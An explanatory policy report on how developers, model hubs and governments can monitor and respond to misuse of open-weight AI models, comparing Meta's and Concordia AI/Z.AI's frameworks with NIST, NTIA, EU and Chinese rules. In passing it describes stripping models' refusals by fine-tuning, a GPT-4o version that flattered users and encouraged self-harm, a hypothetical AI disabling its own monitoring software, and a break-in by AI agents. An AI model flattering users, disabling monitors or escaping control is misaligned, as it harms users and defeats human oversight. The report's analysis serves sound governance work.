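# Monitoring and Responding to Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models After Release

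## What a developer loses and keeps when it publishes model weights

The AI model behind a chatbot is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and a computer big enough to load them can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other software can connect to. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

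An open-weight release usually gives away less than an open-source one. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with Llama. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, data and code with no restriction on use. For misuse after release, the step from sending requests to a model to downloading it matters far more than the others. The same report estimates that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

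The case for publishing model weights is serious. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a free download lets universities and small firms study and build on work they could never have afforded. Outside researchers can test the model for flaws independently. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own machines and keep the records there, and speakers of a language the developer neglected can train the model in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists all these benefits, and a November 2025 update to the previous edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) adds transparency and reproducibility. The 2026 edition cautions that outside scrutiny makes finding flaws more likely but does not guarantee it, and it limits its judgement that the benefits may outweigh the added risk to models that are not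 capable enough to be dangerous.

### From the developer to the user

In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, draws on the workshop to map the organisations between a developer and a user. Several of its examples form a single path from developer to user.

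Meta trains Llama and publishes the weights. The files go onto a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face, ModelScope or Civitai that hosts model files for download. A research group downloads Llama and trains it further on medical material to make Meditron. Meditron is a derivative, a model made by altering a released one. People usually make derivatives by further training, or fine-tuning, but they can also merge the weights of several models.

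Someone who modifies a model can publish just an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the base model's behaviour, instead of a whole new model. The common type is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a large grid of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to the original, so the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 LoRA for that grid holds 65,536, about 0.4 percent as many. Such small files take little compute to train and are easy to share.

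*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware a person would have needed in early 2025 to run the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. At its original precision of 16 bits per weight, the model fills at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory and needs 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors, at about $25,000 each. Storing every weight in 8 bits, a form of compression called quantization, halves the memory and lowers the minimum to eight processors, or roughly $200,000 before the cost of servers. Quantization can reduce the model's performance. Eight H100s are far from ordinary equipment, but smaller models need much less. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs on a personal computer. A repackaged copy is an existing model that someone has compressed or converted so that it runs on ordinary hardware. The person who posts it is usually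 neither the developer nor the modifier.

End users can run the model on their own machines, run it on a rented cloud machine, or reach it through hosted inference. In hosted inference, a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells or gives away access to it.

Real paths are more complicated than this one. A model may be fine-tuned several times or not at all. Hugging Face both stores files and runs models for users. A developer can also host its own open-weight model, as DeepSeek does by selling API access to v3, whose weights anyone can download.

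Who can misuse a model also depends on what others have done to it since its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users do not alter weights and rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can train adapters on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a model in full, and the best-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to the developer's. Looking at each tier separately understates the problem, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A derivative whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed is a safety-stripped model, and the people who post such models often label them "uncensored". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,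 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable safeguards. The largest models are still expensive to run, even after someone else has altered them, which limits who can use them.

### Four powers before and after release

When a developer runs a model only on its own servers, every request passes through equipment it controls. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* lists the resulting powers in its definition of a closed model: the developer can see who is using the model and for what, restrict it, update it and withdraw it. Publishing the weights affects each of these powers differently.

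| Power | Developer of a hosted model | Developer of a released model | Hubs and inference hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Can monitor requests to its service | Sees requests to its own service, if it runs one; elsewhere has only indirect signs | A host can monitor the requests it serves; a hub can see uploads and downloads |
| Blocking a user | Can close the account | Can close accounts on its own service, or refuse a download before it happens | A host can close an account; a hub can suspend an uploader |
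| Patching every copy | One change reaches every user | Can publish a corrected version, which others may ignore | A host can update the copy it runs |
| Withdrawing the model | Can switch it off | Can stop its own downloads and service | A hub can delete files; a host can stop running the model |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the differences in the lower half of the table. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, as Casper and colleagues noted, people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. The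 developer can also release software with the weights to screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can turn that software off.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still withdraw the model, but less effectively. A takedown, which removes a model's files or page from a hosting platform, is a significant barrier to many casual offenders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* similarly says that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that releasing a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Neither step changes the products that other companies have already built on the weights.

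How much a developer can see of a model's use after publishing its weights depends on where people run it. On a private machine, only the user sees the requests. On a host's servers, the host can monitor them much as the developer of a closed model would, and Srikumar and colleagues argue that hosts should do so and enforce their own terms. The share of use that takes place on such servers therefore matters a great deal, but in 2024 Srikumar and colleagues called it unclear how far users preferred cloud versions to local ones. For use elsewhere, Tse and colleagues suggest inspecting derivatives on public hubs, sharing early warnings across the industry, and watching for abuse of comparable closed models, on the theory that offenders will try similar things with open ones. They concede that none of this fully restores the lost visibility. A provenance test, a method for inferring which base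 model a given model descends from, can help connect a derivative to its origin, but someone has to find the derivative first.

The power to block a particular person is probably the easiest to overestimate. Some developers use a gated download, which requires users to give details or accept terms before downloading the files. This controls only the initial download. Once an approved user has passed the file to a friend or posted it on another site, the developer has no account to close. It may still have a legal claim, because many licences forbid harmful uses, but usually only the rightsholder or its delegate can enforce a licence, and somebody must identify the offender and pay for the case. Hubs are only slightly better placed. Their enforcement relies on logins, so, as Srikumar and colleagues observe, it works better on registered users who upload models than on people who download them.

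These cases suggest that release spreads the four powers among different parties more than it eliminates them. An inference host holds all four over the copy it runs. A hub can delete its own copy and suspend its own account holders. Only the owner of a private machine has any of them over a copy on that machine. The ability to patch or withdraw every copy is lost entirely, because no organisation knows where every copy is.

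The developer of a hosted model has only partial control over misuse. It sees the requests but often little of what people do with the answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override the model's safeguards too. All four powers also depend on the weights staying private. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a thief would have much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. The developer of an open model keeps very little control, so the hosted model still has the advantage on every row of the table.

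Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time. This is the argument for staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few vetted parties first and publishes the weights later, if at all. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This account is partly Z.AI's description of its own conduct, since it comes from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which the company wrote jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The sequence still makes sense, because until Z.AI published the weights, it could observe how people used the model and decide against publishing them.

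### What to ask about a released model

If a developer's powers shrink in this way, its general statements about responsibility are hard to judge, but four narrower questions are easier to answer with evidence.

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and manage severe risks from their models, and most also publish licences and documentation with each release. A promise in these documents to monitor misuse means something different for a released model than for a hosted one, so it matters whether the developer promised to watch its own service, public hubs, or use in general, and what it said it would do if it found misuse.

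The developer, the hub and the inference host each see a different part of a model's use, and none of them sees use on private machines. A developer that reports no serious misuse may have looked and found none, or may have had no means of looking. The report reads the same in either case, but it is evidence about misuse only if the developer looked.

After a developer publishes model weights, it may have little part in responding to misuse. Srikumar and colleagues assigned monitoring for misuse to developers, among others, but assigned punishing violations to hosting services and app makers. A developer that finds a problem may therefore have to ask someone else to act on it. Taking down a page or closing an account may not make the model any harder to get.

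No one can repair the copies of a model already in circulation, so a developer can apply most of what it learns from misuse only to models it has not yet published. Tse and colleagues give guiding the development of the next generation of models as one purpose of monitoring after release. Before each new release, the developer can again filter the training data differently, test the model against the kinds of tampering that people used on the last one, publish in stages, or withhold the weights. Showing that misuse influenced a later release requires both a change in that release and evidence, from the developer or the record of its decisions, that the misuse was the reason for the change.

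## What open-weight developers' own documents promise

Meta and Z.AI, which both publish model weights, have each helped write a detailed document on managing the risks. Meta's is a safety framework for its own conduct. Z.AI wrote its document with Concordia AI for developers in general. Other companies that publish weights, such as Google, Mistral and Alibaba, set their own policies, which can't be inferred from these two documents.

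A useful post-release promise specifies who will act, what event requires them to act, and what they will do. If it also sets a deadline and requires the developer to publish the result, outsiders can check whether the developer kept the promise.

### Meta's framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. It applies only to outcomes that are plausible, devastating in scale, out of reach without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. Meta deals with other harms through separate processes, so the framework does not cover much of the misuse that people are likely to find after a release, such as fake sexual images or a fraud with a few hundred victims.

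Most of Meta's text concerns the period before release, and its clauses on what happens afterwards are much looser. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it promises to test the safeguards against adversaries who can retrain the model. It also promises to train the model further in dangerous subjects, to estimate the most capable that anyone could make it. These priorities are sensible because Meta will lose most of its control over the model on release.

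The clause closest to a duty to respond to misuse concerns Meta's preparedness report, the risk report it publishes with a frontier model release. Meta promises to update this report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment. Its two examples are that the model "was involved in a major incident" and that Meta has made the model available in a less restricted form, for instance by publishing weights it had previously kept closed. Meta does not define a major incident or say how many days "promptly" allows. The clause could require an update after any major incident, or it could let Meta leave the report alone if it decides the incident revealed nothing new about the model's risks. Either way, the clause does not require Meta to change the model.

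Meta's brief commitment on incident response describes a "comprehensive global incident response program" that identifies incidents from sources inside and outside the company and reports critical ones "as appropriate". Meta does not say who receives these reports or promise to publish them. Outside sources are important for open-weight models because most news of their misuse will come from people other than the developer.

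Meta makes two promises about monitoring. On cybersecurity, it says it will watch for malicious use and for breaches of its safeguards "across our products". On chemical and biological risks, it says, without mentioning products, that it will continue to monitor how well its safeguards work after deployment and will develop further ones. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post dated a day after the framework, describes automated systems that monitor "live traffic" for unexpected problems. The post applies the framework's standards to open, API and closed deployments, but Meta can monitor live traffic only when people use its own service.

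The framework ends with a list of research aims, including more advanced methods of monitoring models after deployment. Meta notes that some requirements do not apply to every type of deployment but does not specify which of the post-release clauses cover open releases. Meta does not promise anywhere in the framework to search model hubs for dangerous derivatives, stop distributing weights after an incident, or publish a corrected version.

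### Which clauses reach weights running elsewhere

Suppose a criminal group downloads a Meta model covered by the framework, removes its trained refusals, and runs it on rented machines to attack a chain of hospitals. Monitoring across Meta's products would not detect the attack, because the group never uses them.

If an investigator or a newspaper then identifies the model, the incident response programme can take up the case, since it accepts information from outside. The promise to update the preparedness report also applies, regardless of whose computers ran the model. Before deploying a later model, Meta assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, including "reported incidents from other relevant models". It also uses serious incidents and near misses to decide which threats to study. The hospital attack could therefore affect the next release, but Meta does not commit to any particular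 change, and none of these provisions affects the group's copy of the model.

Meta could apply the clause on chemical and biological safeguards to published weights without outside reports or access to anyone's private machine. It has the same weights as everyone else, so it can test whether the trained refusals in its own copy still hold against newly discovered attacks. But Meta does not promise to do this for published weights, and it could satisfy the clause by checking only the models in its own products, where additional filters screen requests and answers.

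Another clause, on modified models, is harder to interpret because it does not specify whose modifications it covers. Minor modifications to a frontier model inherit the original's risk rating and "remain subject to at least equivalent mitigations". Meta can follow this rule when it fine-tunes a model itself, but it cannot impose safeguards on models that others modify.

The clauses that apply beyond Meta's own products mostly depend on someone else discovering the misuse and identifying the model. Meta does not describe how it looks for reports of misuse or where an outsider should send one.

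### Changes since the 2025 version

Meta published an earlier version of the framework, titled *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025. Meta (2025) did not promise an incident response programme or updates to risk reports, both of which the 2026 version's change log lists as additions. In 2025 Meta only expected to update the framework. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The pre-release assessment now also covers reported incidents involving other models.

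One change goes the other way. Meta's research aims in 2025 included better "post-release monitoring of open source AI models", but the 2026 version refers only to "post-deployment monitoring of models". The new phrase is broad enough to include open-weight models, and the change log does not mention the edit, so it may just reflect Meta's move towards closed models. Still, Meta acknowledged a specific weakness in 2025 that it left out in 2026. Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 framework to argue that developers themselves recognise how underdeveloped the monitoring of open-weight models is, but the 2025 version would have supported the point better.

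Meta also changed its label for models that it rates as high risk, from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026. The difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 version Meta was already supposed to look for safeguards that would reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. The 2026 version explicitly allows Meta to deploy the model once it has validated such safeguards.

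This rule is reasonable for a hosted model, since Meta can repair a safeguard that fails, but with an open-weight model Meta has to be right about the safeguards before it releases the weights. If someone later finds a cheap way to remove them, the model and its dangerous capabilities are already on other people's machines, and Meta's main commitment is to update its report.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta launched its next open-weight models four months after it adopted the new framework. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported the release on 10 August 2026 of the Muse Glimmer family, which Meta designed to run on a laptop. These were the first weights Meta had released since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, according to *Muse Glimmer* (2026), an assessment by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

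Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a larger and more capable closed model, by training it on Muse Spark's outputs. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page includes the model card, which is the documentation that accompanies a model's files, and offers versions compressed for personal computers. The smallest text version is 16.8 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Muse Glimmer can run offline, and Meta then has no traffic to monitor.

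In the card, Meta states that Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under its framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's definition covers a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the three risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
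- It is reasonably likely to match or exceed a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe if left without safeguards.
- Its training used at least 10^26 computing operations.

Independent testing supports Meta's comparison of the two models. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Glimmer at 35 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 57 on its index of general ability.

Under this classification, Meta did not have to publish a preparedness report for Muse Glimmer, because the framework requires one only for Frontier AI. Without a report, the promise to update it after a major incident does not apply. The incident response programme may still apply, since Meta describes it as global and does not limit it to frontier models. A developer that keeps its best model closed and publishes smaller versions could keep releasing weights outside the framework for a long time. The exemption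 would end once a small model matched one that Meta had already judged to be dangerous without safeguards.

Meta voluntarily assessed Muse Glimmer and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three risk areas. It based the chemical and biological rating on tests of this model and inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model with the same rating. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the model posted by another company, reproduces the model card's results on six tests of chemical and biological knowledge and laboratory skill. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, outscored Muse Glimmer on all six. Meta concludes that its model is unlikely to enable new threats "upon release". This is a reasonable argument for treating Muse Glimmer lightly as a catastrophic risk at release, but it provides little evidence about fraud, harassment and other misuse that needs no exceptional capability,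 or about what people might add to the model later.

The card describes no monitoring after release. Meta invites feedback and bug reports through its Hugging Face page, but it does not promise to answer them or provide a separate route for reporting misuse. Meta recommends that deployers add safeguards, test the resulting system, and require a person to confirm irreversible actions. The card makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if people under 18 might use their system.

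With Muse Glimmer, Meta also gave up the licence ban on harmful uses that it had kept with Llama. The model is Meta's first under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, alter and redistribute the files for any purpose if they meet conditions such as preserving notices. The model card lists illegal uses as out of scope and refers to a usage policy, but the licence does not include these restrictions. If someone used Muse Glimmer to build a scam, Meta would have trouble finding a breach of the licence, though the police may have a case.

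Releasing Muse Spark's own weights would be a more demanding test of the framework. On the day Muse Glimmer came out, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta gives two examples of changes that call for an updated preparedness report, and one is moving a model from closed to open.

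In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta found that the previous version reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Any layer that runs on Meta's servers would be missing from a downloaded copy. An updated report for an open Muse Spark would have to show that the remaining layers are enough, even against someone who retrains the model.

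### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues address open-weight models more directly than Meta does. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, with different advice for each.

A model is in the green zone if its risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. The developer can publish the full weights and documentation, and the framework then calls for "post-release impact monitoring via available feedback channels". It doesn't specify the channels, but a discussion page on a hub, like the one Meta uses for Muse Glimmer, seems to qualify. Such feedback is good at revealing faults that annoy honest users, but people who misuse a model successfully have no reason to report it, so the developer would learn of the misuse only from victims, researchers or other third parties.

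The framework lists some ways to look for misuse more actively, including the indirect signals described earlier. It presents them as techniques developers can use, but does not set a minimum frequency or require developers to publish what they find.

Under the framework, yellow-zone models should have a restricted or staged release, with safeguards from both the developer and the hosting platforms. The framework's example is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Watching use during the restricted stage is probably the most practical form of monitoring in the document, but it ends when the weights become public.

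Under the framework, the developer should suspend or postpone the release of a red-zone model. If a model enters the red zone after release, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses", which the framework does not define. Other passages suggest some candidates: platforms could check users' identities and monitor use, companies could share warnings and coordinate their response to incidents, and investigators could trace derivatives to their source. But the framework does not assign these tasks for a particular emergency or name who would decide to move a published model into the red zone.

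Tse and colleagues recommend different measures depending on how capable an open-weight model is relative to the best closed models: continuous monitoring after release for models that exceed them, standardised tests and shared safety guidance for models level with them, and lighter measures for models well below them. The best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, so continuous monitoring would seldom apply.

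Z.AI co-wrote the framework but does not commit in it to following the recommendations in its own releases or to reporting publicly on whether it has. The framework mainly uses "recommend" and "should", and where it uses "must" it usually leaves the responsible party unnamed. The authors offer no definitive answers, invite developers to build on their work, and treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Z.AI acted in line with the advice on staging at least once, in the GLM-5.3 release, which is a useful precedent but does not oblige the company to do the same for its next model. Z.AI could make a binding commitment in a policy of its own.

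### The promises compared

The table below sets out the post-release provisions in these documents. "None" means that the provision itself contains no such term.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025: observing deployed models | Meta | Observations of models in use and of the wider field | Update the framework | None | None promised for the observations |
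| Meta, 2026: preparedness report | Meta | A change that materially alters the risk assessment, such as a major incident | Update the report | "Promptly" | Implied, with redactions allowed |
| Meta, 2026: incident response | Meta | An incident, or a critical incident for reporting | Identify incidents and report critical ones "as appropriate" | None | None |
| Meta, 2026: cyber misuse | Meta | Continuous | Monitor its products for malicious use and failed safeguards | Ongoing | None |
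| Meta, 2026: chemical and biological safeguards | Meta | Deployment | Monitor how well safeguards work and develop more | Ongoing | None |
| Meta, 2026: framework review | Meta, with sign-off by two named officers | Reason to doubt the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence | Revise the framework | At least every twelve months | Yes, with reasons in a change log |
| Unsloth's copy of the Muse Glimmer card | Users | A comment or bug | Write to Meta through Hugging Face | None | None |
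| Tse and colleagues: green-zone model | Unnamed, presumably the developer | Full release | Monitor impact through feedback channels | None | None |
| Tse and colleagues: model moved to the red zone after release | Unnamed | Reclassification | "Ecosystem-level responses" | None | None |

Meta's review of its own framework is the only provision with a trigger, a fixed deadline and a published result. The review covers the policy, so Meta could complete it on time every year without reporting on the misuse of any particular model.

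### Flexible wording and outside checks

Meta keeps its commitments flexible. It declines to fix a single set of tests because, it says, evaluating AI models is a nascent science. It describes its safeguards as adaptive, so that it can choose measures to suit each deployment. It withholds the full details of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security, and it may redact preparedness reports to protect trade secrets.

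The framework's history gives this argument some support. The 2025 version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta added loss of control only in 2026. A fixed definition of "major incident" from 2025 might well have excluded a case in which an AI system disabled the software monitoring it. With open-weight models, early accounts of an attack may also name the wrong model or none at all, so a strict deadline could force Meta to revise a risk assessment before anyone knew which weights the attackers had used.

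If investigators linked the hospital attack to Meta's model and the preparedness report was unchanged six months later, the flexibility of Meta's promise would leave outsiders no way to tell whether Meta had broken it. Meta might never have received the investigators' findings. It might have decided that the incident was not major or did not alter the risk assessment, or it might even regard six months as prompt.

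Meta's employees are in a better position to judge. The company is developing protocols that would let staff report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The reports would go to the internal governance function and to the two officers who run the framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Reporting could correct an honest mistake or expose a careless team. It would be less useful if the officers had decided to overlook an incident, and the reports would not give the public more information.

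Other parts of the framework suggest that Meta can be specific and still flexible. If a model succeeds on 75 percent of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and delays deployment until harder tests are complete. For biological risks, Meta's illustrative standard is that a model refuses or responds safely at least 80 percent of the time on one test, and 40 percent under a typical range of attacks. Meta reserves the right to change these figures.

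Meta could write its incident clauses in the same way. It could give an example of a major incident and set a number of days for acknowledging a credible report, then revise either one in the next version and explain why. Meta could acknowledge a report without seeing into private machines or immediately determining which model was responsible. The immaturity of AI testing is a good reason to keep the tests flexible, but it does not explain why Meta gives outsiders no address for sending evidence of misuse and no date by which to expect a reply.

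## What governments, standards bodies and industry groups ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says developers should set up channels for outsiders to report misuse of published weights. Its draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends a formal process for dealing with concerns from the public "in a timely fashion". Meta's safety framework does not tell outsiders where to report misuse of the company's published weights. Neither the guide nor Meta's framework sets a response deadline in days.

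Most of the advice on what developers should do after release is voluntary, including NIST's guide. The firmer duties come from Chinese rules on AI agents and from British and American laws on sexual images.

### Dividing the work among companies

Srikumar and colleagues set out 15 measures and assigned each to one or more of four groups: developers, modifiers, hosting services and application builders. Hosting services include model hubs and companies that run models for others. A group can have a supporting role, which means it considers the measure, adapts it or helps others carry it out. Five of the measures mainly concern what happens after release.

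| Measure | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misuse and user feedback | Developers, application builders | Modifiers, hosting services |
| Channels for reporting incidents | Developers, hosting services, application builders | Modifiers |
| Penalties for breaking terms of use | Hosting services, application builders | None |
| Plans for withdrawing a model and responding to incidents | Developers, hosting services | Modifiers |
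| Transparency reports on use and violations | Developers, hosting services, application builders | None |

For developers, monitoring means watching public forums, social media and other places where people discuss or use their models, and giving users a clear way to report problems. Developers can do this without access to anyone's computer. They might find a popular guide to removing a model's refusals, but they would miss a fraudster who works alone and tells no one.

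Hubs have more direct powers. Srikumar and colleagues want them to follow up reports of abuse and make dangerous models harder to find, especially those modified to do harm. A hub can warn an uploader, suspend an account, demand changes to a model, keep it out of search results or report a severe case to the authorities. Srikumar and colleagues also suggest that hubs could review a model's documentation before it goes online. They caution that this would be awkward for projects that release frequent revisions and that it could turn a hub from a neutral platform into a publisher.

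Although modifiers make the derivatives, they do not have the main responsibility for any of these five measures. Under a separate measure, Srikumar and colleagues ask them to add safeguards suited to a model's purpose, including monitoring and a process for handling incidents. The team behind a medical model might well do this, but someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals will not, so the hub has to act in that case.

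The advice on transparency reports is less consistent. Srikumar and colleagues list developers among those who should publish figures on use and violations, but suggest that hosting services do it instead when people may be running a model on their own machines. The second suggestion is more realistic, though a host can only count use on its own servers.

### NIST's draft guide

NIST released the second public draft of its guide on AI misuse risks in January 2025 and, according to NIST, took comments until 15 March. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it a draft in an update dated March 2026. The guide is mainly for the original developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety if misused.

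NIST recommends that developers monitor APIs, hosting platforms and other distribution channels for misuse while protecting users' privacy. Cheap automated scans would come first, and people would then check what the scans flagged. NIST also recommends that developers periodically test whether their monitoring catches misuse, and that they ask the companies that distribute their models to watch for misuse and share information about it.

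The automated scans require a service that handles users' requests. In an appendix, NIST gives narrower advice for published weights. It says developers should maintain a feedback mechanism for learning of misuse and work with hubs on versions distributed to increase misuse. NIST's first draft was blunter about the difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted its warning that sharing weights "can significantly limit options to monitor for misuse" and to respond to it.

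NIST's advice on incident response suits open-weight models better. NIST recommends that developers decide who is responsible for responding, plan for new kinds of misuse and consider practice drills. It also recommends that they plan how misuse will influence later models, "especially when reducing access to the model may not be possible". A developer can follow this advice without seeing how people use its model privately, as long as someone else reports the incident. But NIST asks only for a plan, so a developer could follow the advice and still make no changes to its next model in response to misuse.

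NIST also encourages developers to pay researchers for finding flaws and to promise not to sue those who act in good faith. Researchers can test published weights on their own machines without the developer's permission, so a bounty is mainly useful because it gives them a reason to tell the developer what they find. The developer can then warn the hubs that host the model and the companies that use it.

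NIST's guide covers sexual abuse images as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but it only counts a model as a dual-use foundation model if it has at least tens of billions of parameters. According to *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), people make these images with open-weight models of well under 10 billion parameters. Those models fall outside the guide's formal scope, though their developers can still follow its advice.

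### NTIA's case for government monitoring

Like NIST, NTIA is part of the Department of Commerce, but it gave the main monitoring task to the federal government. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes that officials collect and evaluate evidence about open-weight models and act when the risks justify it. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and prepare possible responses. For example, to address biological weapons, officials might track how well leading models answer laboratory questions and tighten controls on certain materials once scores reached a set level.

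Officials would also measure what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and open-weight models catching up. Tests of closed models would then give early warning of what people will soon be able to download. NTIA emphasises early warning because restrictions work best before anyone publishes weights with a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the gap is less than a year, which would leave the government little time to act.

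This proposal avoids much of the visibility problem because officials can study models and their effects on society without reading users' requests. But it is a poor way to catch a particular offender. A rise in fraud might show up in national statistics long before anyone could tell whether the criminals had used a model, or which one.

Governments have powers that developers lack. NTIA suggested that the US government could require audits of some closed models where it has the authority, or order platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. The government could also act outside the AI industry, for instance by restricting physical materials. But NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and expected the necessary staff and systems to be expensive. NTIA also warned that disclosure requirements could be costly for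 small companies and expose trade secrets. In its *Conclusion*, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out future restrictions.

The government would still depend on companies for some of its evidence. NTIA lists data from developers and AI platforms among the useful sources, and NIST asks developers to send verified reports of misuse, in a standard format, to incident databases and other developers. Government analysts could look across those reports for patterns that no single company would notice, but their analysis would be limited by how much misuse developers and hubs find.

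### Developer duties in the EU and China

The EU and China put more of the work on developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a chapter on safety and security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on that chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what a developer's own policy might look like. Like Meta's framework, the example addresses catastrophic risks.

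China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework classifies AI risks and sets out technical and governance measures against them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as partly a response to the spread of open models around the world.

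Version 3.0 gives more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, describes an appendix on managing them. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and shut down any remaining processes. The organisation running an agent can take all of these steps, but a developer that only published the underlying model's weights cannot.

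The same problem affects a policy that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A company that hosts its own agent can reasonably do this. But if a stranger runs the agent on their own machine, the developer of the underlying model cannot make them use tools to block bad behaviour. The requirement makes more sense if "developer" means the company that built the agent, which may have no connection to the company that trained the model.

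China also appears to be moving towards more control before release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers could freely publish models with basic capabilities, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay within China.

Tighter control would also make some defensive work harder. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The more restricted American models had proved less useful for the job.

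### Laws on sexual image generators

Lawmakers have gone further on sexual abuse images. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a generator of child sexual abuse images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the offence covers programs and services intended to produce this material, and that a general-purpose model is not covered just because it can do so. The Act also criminalises generators of non-consensual intimate images of adults.

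The offence is therefore aimed at people such as those who train an adapter to produce abuse images, or who keep or share one. It does not make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for monitoring how others use it. Because possession is a crime, police can act against someone with a copy of the adapter on a private machine, where the developer and the hub have no power.

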